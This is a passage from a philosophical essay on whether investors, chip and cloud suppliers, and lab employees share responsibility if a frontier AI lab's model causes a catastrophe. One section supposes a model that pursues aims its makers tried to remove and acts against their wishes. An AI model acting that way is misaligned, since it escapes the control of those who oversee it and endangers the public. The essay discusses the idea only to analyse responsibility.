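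John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, said in 2017 that the line between contributing to harm and being linked to it is not sharp. For banks, he thought the classification depended on how far the bank had enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and what it had done to reduce the risk. Anthropic's recent investors would find it hard to argue that they did not know of the risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus told them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A duty to use leverage would affect these investors less, because few of them have any. The chip and cloud companies that bought shares in November received non-voting stock, although they do have leverage as suppliers.

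The OECD's general guidance on due diligence also requires a contribution to be substantial, which excludes trivial ones. The philosophical tests lack this threshold, which would exclude the caterer but not the cloud company. It doesn't help much with employees. The Guiding Principles are for businesses, so they treat a pretraining researcher's work as part of what the lab does and don't classify her contribution separately.

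### How AI experts spread responsibility

Experts on AI risk place most of the responsibility for addressing it on developers and governments. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all of the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the same for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI typically had ratings of 2 to 3.

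The responsibility of compute suppliers is less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe infrastructure providers' responsibility as "comparatively low" in one passage and as moderate to high across many risks in another. Their category includes both compute and data providers, which some of the experts thought should be separate. They say disagreement about infrastructure providers is largely normative, because it depends partly on how much weight to give distant causes compared with near ones. More data on supply chains would therefore not settle it. Investors and employees were not among the seven kinds of actor they considered.

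A high rating doesn't show that an actor does harm. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and they acknowledge that they did not ask about these separately. A government can be rated 5 because it ought to act and has the power to, although it has built nothing. It is then like someone in the cart cases who should put a rock in the way, while a developer can get the same rating because it is pushing the cart.

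Even the causal part of the definition is ambiguous. Saeri and colleagues explain causal influence in their introduction by asking who allows the harm to materialise by failing to act, but when they explain the ratings, they define it as the extent to which an actor "causes or contributes to the harms". So even a separate rating for causal influence might not have distinguished allowing harm from doing it. The ratings are useful evidence of whom experts expect to deal with the risks, but they are little help in deciding how strict a cloud company's duty is.

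In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that those in the roles experts judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. The sample did not include several leading labs because they were not listed at the time. Still, an investor in a listed developer may have had less warning from the company than Anthropic's new shareholders did, which would matter on Ruggie's test of what an investor should have known.

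### The accounts side by side

Philosophers devised these tests for other cases, so applying them to AI takes some interpretation. Suppose the catastrophe happens and, on Foot's, Quinn's and Woollard's tests, the lab's decisions do not break the sequence linking outside suppliers to the harm. Barry and Øverland's treatment of arms dealers suggests that they would still count those suppliers as enablers.

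| Contribution | Foot | Quinn | Woollard | Barry and Øverland | UN Guiding Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New investment before training | No clear place | Does harm | Does harm | Enables | Usually directly linked, may contribute |
| Shares bought from an earlier holder | Allows at most | Allows at most | Allows at most | Allows at most | Directly linked, if the buyer is an institution |
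| General grant with a board seat | No clear place for the money; allows what the seat could prevent | Does harm | Does harm | Enables | Unclear, since the scheme is for businesses |
| Customer payments | Does harm, if they keep training going | Does harm | Does harm | Enables | Unclear, perhaps directly linked |
| Pretraining research | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm | Part of the lab's own conduct |
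| Safety research built into the model | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm | Part of the lab's own conduct |
| Approving a release without the required tests | Allows | Does harm | Depends on whose barrier it was | Enables | Part of the lab's own conduct |
| General support, if large enough to count | Does harm, if it keeps training going | Does harm | Does harm | Enables | Part of the lab's own conduct |
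| One-off chip sale | No clear place | Does harm | Does harm | Enables | May contribute, if substantial and foreseeable |
| Continuing cloud service | Does harm, by sustaining | Does harm | Does harm | Enables, though the energy condition suggests doing | May contribute, if substantial and foreseeable |

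## Whether the developer's own decision shields its contributors

A frontier lab decides for itself whether to train and release a model. An outside supplier who sold it chips can therefore argue that responsibility for the results passed to the lab when it made a free and informed choice. In this argument the lab is an intervening agent, someone whose free choice comes between a contributor's act and the harm. The supplier can make this argument even if she admits that the lab could not have trained the model without her.

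### Why a free choice might break the chain

The standard form of the argument comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They thought that courts decide who caused a harm by using distinctions people already draw in ordinary life, as Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns, he has burned it down. But if the flames are about to go out and a stranger, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has burned down the forest, even though there would have been no fire without the cigarette.

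The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Causation in the Law", which shares its title with Hart and Honoré's book, describes how courts decide whether a defendant caused a harm. A court first asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If not, the court asks whether she contributed in the right way, and the answer is usually no if a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act, came between her act and the harm. Suppose a burglar breaks into a house, and the police officer who comes to investigate pockets the owner's wallet. The officer would not have been there without the burglary, but the law is unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for the loss of the wallet. Hart and Honoré explained that people who ask for a cause want to know what was out of the ordinary, and stop looking further back once they find something new and independent. In *Commonsense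 Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on psychology experiments and concludes that the two principles they relied on, abnormality and choice, are well founded.

A lab's suppliers fit this pattern badly. The stranger with the petrol wanted the forest to burn, and Hart and Honoré were thinking of people who deliberately exploit a situation someone else created. A lab does not want a catastrophe, and its choice is not fully informed if it wrongly thinks its model is safe. The principle would therefore protect a supplier best when the lab knew exactly what its model would do and wanted it to happen, which is when supplying the lab seems least defensible.

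A lab that buys compute and trains a model with it is also doing nothing abnormal. In the English case of *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office*, a government department took young offenders on an outing to the seaside, where they vandalised some yachts. The offenders' choice did not protect the department from a claim for damages, because it was fairly predictable. The encyclopedia entry suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they only give them an opportunity. Google has promised Anthropic more money if it meets its revenue targets, which gives the lab a reason to grow as well as the opportunity.

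Criminal law gives more weight to free choices. If one person helps another to commit a burglary, the burglar is the principal and the helper is an accomplice, and the law of complicity determines when the accomplice shares the guilt. Sanford Kadish, a scholar of criminal law, argued in 1985 that this body of law exists because the principal acts freely. On his view, the accomplice therefore does not cause the burglary, and the law needs some ground other than causation for convicting her. In *Reckless Complicity* (1997), Kadish finds that ground in her intention to help with the crime, which makes it her own. Recklessness is generally not enough to convict an accomplice, although someone who recklessly kills a person directly can be guilty of manslaughter.

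A father lends his car to a daredevil son who has never learned to drive, and the son kills someone. Most people think the father deserves less punishment than the son, and Kadish asks why. The father's act was less likely to lead to a death, since the son also had to drive badly, but that does not explain our leniency. Suppose a man drives over a mountain road in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes. Rain falls suddenly, the road freezes, and he skids into a hitchhiker. This death also depended on a series of unlucky events, yet Kadish doubts that we think any better of the driver for that. Kadish thinks we are lenient towards the father because we see human actions as unlike all other events in the world, in that they cause things but are not themselves caused.

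Kadish does not find this way of thinking rationally convincing. He calls its origin "a bit mysterious" and suspects that it is a product of evolution. He also argues that the law could in principle punish reckless help if the helper knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and gave substantial assistance. Under such a law, lending a car to a likely arsonist could be a crime, but showing the arsonist how to fasten the seat belt would not be. Kadish opposes such a law because he thinks America already overuses criminal punishment, but this objection is no reason to excuse anyone morally. His argument therefore does little to excuse a supplier who knows that a lab is taking a serious risk, even though he did much to explain why the law treats free choices as special.

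### Accomplices as causes

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, rejects the idea that another person's free act stops an accomplice from causally contributing to the outcome. If you pay a hitman to kill your enemy and he does it, the death is a consequence of what you did. This is true even though he could have changed his mind after you paid him, just as a throw has consequences even though the wind could have changed after the ball left your hand. Gardner still holds that the hitman is the killer and you are not, because nobody can perform the act of killing through another killer. On his view, both the principal (here, the hitman) and the accomplice make a difference to the world, but the accomplice does so through the principal.

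If Gardner is right, the supplier still has something to answer for when the lab makes the decision, but it is helping the lab do what it did rather than doing it herself. Gardner also doubts that people should fundamentally care more about avoiding their own wrongs than about preventing other people's. He thinks it is usually fine to concentrate on our own conduct, because we have more control over it and policing everyone else would be a poor use of our attention. That is a better excuse for a bookkeeper at a chip factory than for a cloud company that knows what a lab is training and can switch off its servers.

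But Gardner is writing about accomplices in wrongdoing, and a lab might cause a catastrophe without doing wrong. If it took every precaution anyone could reasonably ask for, and the risk was worth taking, its suppliers would have contributed to a terrible harm but not to a wrong. If Coxon is right that the labs are gambling with other people's lives, though, a lab does wrong as soon as it takes the gamble, and a supplier who knowingly helps is an accomplice whether or not anyone dies.

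### Sharing the lab's project

The stranger with the petrol took over responsibility for the fire partly because he was not acting together with the man who threw the cigarette. A lab's staff do act together, so a pretraining researcher can hardly treat the colleague who approves the release as a stranger.

According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz, a philosopher of law, holds that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong that others do, or a harm that they cause, is accountable for it, regardless of how much difference she made. For example, an airman who took part in the bombing of Dresden may have had no effect on the number of people who died, but he has a moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. That connection calls for regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. Against Gardner's causal view of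 complicity, Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless complicity* that someone can be an accomplice without contributing causally to the crime, so long as her help was of a kind that could have contributed.

Kutz argues that the airmen are connected because each intends to do his part in something the group does. A researcher who writes training code likewise intends to do her part in training the lab's next model, whereas a chip maker intends to sell chips. If the lab never uses the chips, the researcher's plan has failed, but the chip maker's plan succeeded when the lab paid. This difference between employees and outside suppliers doesn't depend on which of them contributed more.

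Applying the principle is harder when nobody intends the harm. The airmen meant to bomb a city, but lab staff do not mean to kill anyone. If the principle covered only people who intend to take part in causing harm, it would cover nobody at a frontier lab. Extending it to everyone who takes part in an activity that turns out to be harmful would make an aircraft engineer accountable for a crash no one could have foreseen. It seems better to say that the staff jointly run a risk. Those who know about the danger, as Hubinger does, intentionally help to run that risk, even though they hope no harm results.

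Courts have struggled with the same difficulty. In *Regina v Hyde*, three men attacked someone who died, and the prosecution could not prove which man struck the fatal blow. The court held that all three could be guilty of murder if they had foreseen that one of them might strike it. Kadish objected that people could then be convicted of murder without the intention it requires. The UK Supreme Court abandoned the rule in 2016, in *R v Jogee*, and now treats foresight only as evidence of intention. The change counts against blaming every researcher as though she had made her colleagues' decisions herself, but it does not clear her, since people can share responsibility for a death without being murderers.

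Some staff might deny that they share the lab's project. A safety researcher, for example, may wish the lab would stop building more powerful models, and work there only to limit the damage. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers an alternative to Kutz's account. In this alternative, complicity can come from a person's professional role, because the role depends on the principles that make up the organisation. This seems right for a researcher whose work goes into the models the lab sells. Her private reservations may help to justify what she does, but she still takes part in the lab's project.

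Kutz's principle would make a researcher partly accountable for a catastrophe her lab caused, but it does not settle whether she must give up her career to avoid that. The Dresden example concerns what the airmen owed after the raid, not how much they should have sacrificed to avoid flying. Still, a researcher who accepts the principle can no longer say that the lab does the harm while she merely helps. If the lab has a strict duty not to do harm, that duty falls on the people who act together as the lab, including her.

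Google is harder to classify because it is both a cloud supplier to Anthropic and a large shareholder in it. Unlike a mere supplier, it holds shares that pay off only if Anthropic does well. But a company can want Anthropic to succeed without taking part in its project. Google also runs a rival lab, Google DeepMind, which would be odd for a full member of that project.

Owning shares in a lab gives a supplier a motive to join in the lab's project, but it can own them without joining in, so its conduct is a better guide to whether it is a partner. A supplier that plans data centres around one lab's needs, and provides more money as the lab grows, is helping to carry out the lab's plans in a way that a chip wholesaler is not. By that standard, Google looks like a partner in expanding Anthropic's computing but not in deciding what to train or when to release it, and the shares it bought in November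 carry no votes.

### The paralysis argument

If people can be responsible for harms that come about through other people's choices, there has to be some limit, because almost everything anyone does affects what others choose. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, show how much trouble the lack of one can cause. They do not accept the argument's conclusion. They use it to put pressure on the standard view of doing and allowing harm. The argument has five steps:

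1. Ordinary acts change who exists. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can affect which of 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. Not every trip changes a conception, but each has a significant chance of doing so.
2. The people who exist because of you go on to affect others. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal. As the generations pass, your trip leads to many deaths and prevents many others.
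3. You have no more reason to expect harm from driving than from staying at home. But you do the harm that results from driving, whereas if you sit still you merely allow harm to happen.
4. On the standard view, reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than reasons to benefit people. The lives that your trip saves therefore do not make up for the lives that it ends.
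5. These distant effects matter far more than anything you can foresee, such as having milk for breakfast. So you should stay at home, and in general do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen support the fourth step with an example involving a pair of dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar, but it also saves a life if the total is below average and kills someone otherwise. Anyone who holds the standard view should refuse to roll, even though a death is about as likely as a rescue. Doing good also doesn't count for more than letting good happen. If you have the only dose of a drug, and can either save one person with it or let someone else use it to save five, you should let the five be saved. Allowing great benefits to justify doing harm doesn't answer the objection, since Nye, who argued from similar distant effects, directed it at constraints that allow such exceptions. The Global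 Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes the resulting way of life as freezing in place until one starves.

Parents choose to have children, and drivers choose to look at their phones, so a natural reply is that you do no harm when the causal chain runs through other people's voluntary choices. Quinn suggested an exception roughly like this, for harms that are remote from what we do and more directly traceable to someone else's wrongdoing.

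MacAskill and Mogensen answer that saying you did the harm in such cases only sounds wrong. Saying that someone killed a person usually suggests that he held the weapon, but nobody misunderstands the statement that Hitler and Stalin killed millions. It also seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if he could easily buy them elsewhere. They argue that the standard view can explain this only if the seller can be actively involved in harm that the dictator chooses to inflict.

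*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) accepts that the arms sale defeats the reply. But the example shows only that some free choices leave the chain intact. A dealer who knows what the dictator will do with the guns clearly differs from a shopper who has no idea that her trip will lead to a murder a century later. One could also condemn the sale under a separate rule against complicity, as criminal law does, and reserve the rule against doing harm for people who act directly.

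Still, anyone who relies on intervening choices faces a dilemma. If free choices never break the causal chain, then a pretraining researcher's algebra teacher and the bus driver who took the researcher to work both do harm when the researcher's model kills people. If free choices always break it, then an arms dealer does no harm, and neither does someone who has read Anthropic's warning about existential risks and invests anyway.

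MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way out is to devote one's whole life to improving the long-run future. Someone who does this aims at benefits on the same scale as the deaths of future people, so she is no longer weighing those deaths against a carton of milk. But this hardly helps with the dilemma, since the teacher and the bus driver would have to justify their work by its effects on the distant future.

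### Foreseeability, purpose and added risk

Unruh proposes limiting the duty not to do harm by how close the harm is to the act. When a driver hits a pedestrian, many other people have contributed, including the driver's parents, the doctor who cured her of an illness, and the pedestrian's boss, who insisted on an early start, but none of them did harm. The duty would cover only harms that were reasonably foreseeable or that followed directly from the act. Suppose a dog smells your shopping and runs across the road, distracting a pedestrian, who drops a cereal bar that a child with a peanut allergy finds and eats. You did not do harm to the child, because the allergic reaction was neither foreseeable nor a direct result of your act.

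This excuses the algebra teacher, but Unruh doesn't think it answers the paralysis argument. You can foresee that someone will probably die because of your shopping trip, even if you can't foresee who. People seem responsible for harms they can foresee only in general terms. Someone might pour an unknown chemical into a well, knowing that it will eventually form a poison but not when, or what the poison will do. She does harm to whoever drinks it. Unruh thinks the same is true of someone who orders another person to pour it, so an intervening agent does not shield the person who gave the order.

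Unruh also considers whether people have a general permission to impose small risks, since without it nobody could permissibly use a cooker or drive a car. Such a permission does not defeat the paralysis argument either, because its premise is that distant harm is close to certain.

The solution Unruh accepts is to ask whether an act raises anyone's risk. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall on the traffic, she puts the drivers below in danger. Now suppose a rock is already there, and Ann swaps it for an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car, so Ann does harm if it kills someone. But the swap puts no driver in more danger. Unruh argues that shopping trips are like the swap, because for any future person, your trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Unruh's later article,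 *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), defends the general rule that when an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

MacAskill and Mogensen raise an objection to judging acts by people's chances beforehand. In their example, a town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of passengers. The ambulance would give everyone in the town a better chance of survival, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh replies that the duty not to harm concerns each harm separately, not a person's overall prospects. The ambulance raises everyone's risk of being run over and killed, and this is still a harm even though a lower risk of dying from illness compensates people for it.

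Unruh's test works well for both sides of the dilemma. An arms dealer ordinarily raises the risk to the dictator's subjects, even though the dictator decides whether to shoot. The algebra teacher had no reason to think that her lessons would make a catastrophe more likely. If the insiders are right about AI, someone who pays for a more powerful model adds to everyone's risk, whether or not the lab freely decides to train it. Ann, by contrast, only changes which people die when she swaps the rocks. The test works less well for the arms dealer that MacAskill and Mogensen describe. A rival would have made the same sale, so the dealer seems to raise nobody's risk.

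Purpose is a much worse test on its own. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* reports David O'Brien's suggestion, which draws on the traditional distinction between intended and merely foreseen harms. If the strict duty covers only harms that people intend or use as a means, you may go shopping, because you do not intend the distant deaths that follow. But this rule would not explain why a driver on his way to rescue five people may not run over a man in the road, since the man's death is only a side effect. It would also release everyone at a frontier lab from the strict duty, because nobody there wants a catastrophe.

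Whether the lab's free choice excuses a contributor depends mostly on whether she could foresee the danger and whether she added to it. A supplier who can see that her sale adds to the danger cannot excuse herself by pointing to the lab's choice, even if she does not share the lab's aims. Purpose is more useful for distinguishing the researcher who takes part in the lab's project from the supplier who only sells to it.

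### When the model acts against its makers' wishes

In the kind of catastrophe that many lab staff fear most, the model does something that nobody at the lab wanted. Its action is then a second link, after the developer's decision, between contributors and the harm. If a free choice can shield those who contributed to it from responsibility, perhaps the model's choice shields the lab and its contributors.

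The law offers no such protection to people who use machines. According to the encyclopedia entry, someone who kills with a spring-gun or a man-trap counts as killing directly, however complex the mechanism, and even if it leaves something to chance. The fact that nobody fully understands how a model works offers no protection either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an illusionist with an enormous box that contains millions of hidden mechanisms. He tells you that if you press the button on top, the person in the middle of the front row will somehow end up dead. If you press it and she dies, you have killed her. The same holds for machines that make decisions. In the ambulance example, the AI determines whom to run over, but that does not excuse the town for buying it.

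Unlike a man-trap, an advanced model may understand what it is doing and pursue aims that its makers tried to remove. In that case it is more like the young offenders at the seaside, whose choices did not protect the department because it had charge of them and could predict what they might do. A lab also has charge of its model, and it made the model. Criminal law treats someone who drugs, hypnotises or deceives another person into causing harm as acting directly, and training shapes a model's aims more deeply than hypnosis shapes a person's, though not always in the way the lab intended. Even if a model were fully responsible for its actions, Gardner's view implies that the lab would still be responsible for its own.

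The law also sometimes holds people responsible for damage done by an animal or machine they own or supervise, even if they did not help cause it. This responsibility would apply more clearly to a lab than to a chip maker, which has no control over the model.

The model's disobedience weakens the outside supplier's defence, which was that the lab freely chose what happened. The lab chose only to train the model, which then did something the lab was trying to prevent. The lab's conduct is therefore less like that of the stranger with the petrol and more like that of the son who borrowed the car from a father who could see the danger. Suppliers have a better defence if a terrorist breaks the lab's rules and uses its model to make a biological weapon, because he intends the deaths and is not working with the lab. But suppliers who knew that the lab's models could help people like him would still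 have to explain why they kept supplying it.

### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court had to decide how far companies that offer a service to everyone are responsible for what some of their users do. A gunman had killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on 1 January 2017, and Islamic State claimed responsibility. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable if they aid and abet certain acts of terrorism by knowingly providing substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to stop it.

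All nine justices sided with the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the court, held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, so as to help it succeed. The companies let almost anyone sign up, and their algorithms recommended Islamic State's posts the same way as any other posts. The family alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with the group but did not say how much, and they did not allege that the group had used the platforms to plan the attack. Thomas worried that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods and services. Kadish gives a similar reason for the law's reluctance to punish reckless help, though he thinks careful limits could meet the concern.

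The Court contrasted the companies with the defendant in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), whose partner, a burglar, had killed a homeowner. She was not at the scene, but for years she had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his business in stolen goods. She was liable for the killing because violence was a foreseeable result of an enterprise she had knowingly helped to run. Thomas reasoned that the more remote the help is from the wrong, the more deliberate it must be for the helper to be liable.

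Like the burglar's partner, a lab's finance staff help regularly, but the burglar was plainly committing crimes and the lab may be doing nothing wrong. A cloud company that rents servers to anyone with a credit card resembles Twitter, but the largest suppliers of frontier labs do not, because they negotiate contracts worth tens of billions of dollars with a single customer. The Court left open the possibility that a company could be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods. It cited an older case in which a drug distributor had mailed a buyer far more morphine than any normal practice would need.

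The ruling does not decide what a lab's suppliers would owe in damages, because the statute covers terrorism and training a frontier model is legal. A company deciding whether to sign a contract also has less reason than a court to worry about effects on commerce in general. But the reasoning shows that distance from the harm can excuse little once a supplier has a special relationship with the customer. Google won in *Taamneh* largely because it had treated Islamic State like any other user, and it could not claim to treat Anthropic like any other customer.

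## Whether it matters that someone else would have contributed

A supplier who knows the danger can still deny that her sale adds to it. If another company would have sold the lab the same chips, refusing to sell would not make the world safer. Investors can make the same argument about their money, and researchers about their work. Politicians have long used it to defend arms sales. Justice Everywhere repeats an allegation that Prince Charles once justified appearing at a Dubai arms fair by arguing that if Britain didn't sell the weapons, "someone else will".

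The argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have made the same contribution. It is strongest when a substitute is certain to step in at once and would do the work just as well and no more carefully. Refusing then prevents nothing, and it costs the contributor pay or profit that she could have put to good use. The same reasoning reduces the credit people can claim for doing good. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not made a difference of 100 lives if another surgeon would have taken the job, in an example from Benjamin Todd quoted on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The same page also covers donors, who can ask whether someone else would have filled a charity's funding gap.

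### Sophie and George

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the next-best candidate would save nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. MacAskill then applies the same reasoning to harmful work. In this example, Sophie can earn more at a petrochemical company than anywhere else and will give much of her pay to good charities. The company would emit as much carbon dioxide with another engineer in her place, and perhaps more, since Sophie cares about the climate and a typical engineer there probably doesn't. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill thinks that the worst-off victims of climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood all this.

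This argument depends on the donations. Without them, the fact that someone else would take Sophie's job shows at most that her taking it does no extra damage, which is not a reason to take it. A researcher who says that someone else would do her work, but spends her salary on herself, has answered an objection without pointing to any benefit to others.

MacAskill also doesn't extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. Other people would fill those jobs too, so being replaceable doesn't by itself make a job acceptable. Part of his explanation is that few morally sensitive people could bring themselves to do such work, but he also thinks the moral objections to it are stronger. One difference is that a hit man intends the death, while an oil company's engineer only foresees the damage. People at frontier labs are like the engineer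 in this respect, though if the insiders are right, they are helping to create a far greater danger than one oil company does.

His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires Schindler for staying. But he deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. A researcher who works hard to make the next model more capable is doing the opposite, so she can appeal to Schindler's example only if she does comparable good with her position or pay.

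The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a person could have reason to refuse a job even when a replacement would do more harm. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart, he describes George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that the work will continue without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a rival who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who wants whatever produces the most welfare, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams doubts that this is right, let alone obvious. He thinks that people are responsible for their own actions in a special way that they aren't for anyone else's.

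Williams bases this on whose plans lead to the result, rather than on the difference between acting and failing to act, which he thinks is too unclear to settle such hard cases. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, but their captain will free the others if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. If Jim refuses and a soldier called Pedro kills all twenty, Williams denies that Jim made this happen, because Pedro acted on his own intentions. (He nevertheless thinks Jim should probably shoot.) Likewise, George's refusal doesn't make his rival zealous, and a researcher who declines a job doesn't make her replacement build anything.

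This explains why George is permitted to refuse, but not why he should. Williams bases that further claim on integrity, which George would lose if he treated his opposition to these weapons as just one more feeling to weigh against the others. MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks many people don't share it because they have no deep commitment against the work on offer. He thinks others have misunderstood their own commitment. For example, someone who opposes oil companies because she wants to limit climate change might serve that aim best by working for one and funding climate projects. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm to pay for Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than resigning would have.

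George could reply that he objects to taking part in weapons research as well as to its results, in which case he has made no mistake. But integrity is a poor basis for a duty to the people the weapons might kill. It would give George, but not his rival, a reason to refuse, simply because the rival has no scruples to betray. If replaceable contributors have a strict duty to refuse, it must come from what they do to the victims.

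### Franz and Sassan

An example from Frances Howard-Snyder, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes it hard to believe that having a replacement turns doing harm into allowing it. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed home sick, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Judged only by whether the harm would have happened without him, Franz merely allows the death. Yet he clearly kills his victim, and Howard-Snyder adds that having Hans in reserve "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

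In the other example, an assassin called Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor himself if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and knows he could shoot Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. This is a problem for Bennett's test, which counts the ways an agent could have moved. Nearly all of Sassan's alternatives would have ended in Victor's death, so the test implies that Sassan only allows it. Bennett replied that we should apply the test to Victor's dying at that particular moment, since most of the alternatives would have delayed his death. But this reply works only because Baxter would have shot later. It would not help with Franz, because Hans would have acted at exactly the same time.

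Tests based on what actually happened avoid this problem. On Quinn's test, Sassan's most direct contribution is his shot, and on Barry and Øverland's, an unbroken process runs from his finger to the wound. Baxter's shot was never part of that process. Likewise, if a pretraining researcher's code goes into a model that kills people, she has done harm even if the lab had ten other good candidates, and a supplier that enables harm does so even if its rivals wanted the contract.

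The examples are less useful for deciding how strict the duty is. Franz and Sassan both want their victims to suffer or die, and neither has a decent reason for what he does. Sassan could also have saved Victor by shooting Baxter. A researcher may have no way of stopping her replacement, and may have a respectable reason for taking the job. We need cases in which a well-meaning person contributes to a harm she can't prevent.

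### Ten people and a river

A harm is overdetermined when more people contribute to it than were needed to produce it. Barry discusses two such cases in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*. In one, ten people push a boulder off a hill and crush the people below, though any five of them could have done it. In the other, ten people independently put waste into a river and poison Sally, who lives downstream, when any five loads would have killed her. None of the ten makes a difference to whether Sally dies, but Barry holds that each still contributes to her death. He thinks we would rightly scoff at anyone who pleaded that the other nine loads were enough.

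Overdetermination differs slightly from replacement. All ten people pollute the river, whereas Hans does nothing as long as Franz turns up. Both can occur when a lab raises money, since some investors give it more than it needs while others wait for a chance to invest. In either case, one person's refusal won't save the victim, so Barry's view of the river case is also relevant to replaceable contributors.

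According to Barry, someone who knows that she makes no difference has a weaker duty than someone who does make one, but a much stricter duty than someone who is not involved at all. Suppose that Susan, one of the ten, can save two other people by dumping her waste, and knows that the others will poison Sally anyway. Barry thinks that Susan may dump it, but not if her load is necessary to kill Sally, even if it is only one of 100 loads needed. Susan makes Sally worse off only when her load is necessary. Otherwise, Sally can't complain that she would have been fine without Susan.

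Barry is less willing to accept Susan's own interests as an excuse. He thinks avoiding a trip to the town dump would not excuse her, and he is not sure that keeping her job would. Even if it did, she would still owe Sally compensation, and if nobody could make the other nine pay, she might owe far more than a tenth of the total.

So Barry seems to think that making no difference helps Susan more when she acts to save others than when she acts to save her job. Similarly, Jim may perhaps shoot a villager who would have died anyway, because nineteen others will live, but Sassan can't justify shooting Victor by pointing to his fee. A researcher who is certain that the lab would replace her can therefore justify staying much more easily by pointing to any lives she saves than by pointing to her shares.

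### Belonging to the set that does the harm

If refusing would not save Sally, it is not obvious why Susan has any duty to refuse. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (Polkamp 2019) sets out Barry and Øverland's answer, which begins with an example. Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people each shovel a load of garden waste into the lake, the water rises, and Robinson drowns. Suppose forty loads are enough to drown him. If people dump their loads one after another, the first forty drown Robinson and the other eleven contribute nothing. If everyone dumps at once, every load helps to raise the water, so each person probably contributes.

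Barry and Øverland argue that Tom has a reason to refrain because he might be one of the people whose actions actually produce the harm. The reason is stronger the more likely this is and the worse the harm. Tom can have this reason even if his action has no chance of changing whether Robinson drowns.

On Shelly Kagan's consequentialist account, a person has a reason not to contribute to a harm only if her contribution might make a difference. In his example, a shop orders 25 more chickens for every 25 it sells. Most purchases change nothing, but the number of buyers might be exactly 25, 50 or 75, in which case the shop would have ordered fewer chickens if any one of them had stayed away. If everyone knows that 67 people will buy, no buyer has this reason, because the shop would order 50 chickens even if one person stayed at home. Barry and Øverland can still say that the first 50 buyers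 have a reason not to buy, since their purchases produce the two orders.

Someone whose money mostly adds to a lab's reserve, like Anthropic's November investors, is more like a person who dumps waste at the same time as everyone else, unless the lab keeps her money separate and never relies on it. She might compare herself instead to one of the last eleven people at the lake, but a bank account doesn't record whose dollar paid for which chip, and even an unspent reserve helps a lab win suppliers.

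Polkamp raises three difficulties:

- People who know that they will not be in the set have no reason to refrain. This is true of the last 17 of the 67 chicken buyers, yet there seems to be something wrong with buying factory-farmed meat or voting for an evil politician even then.
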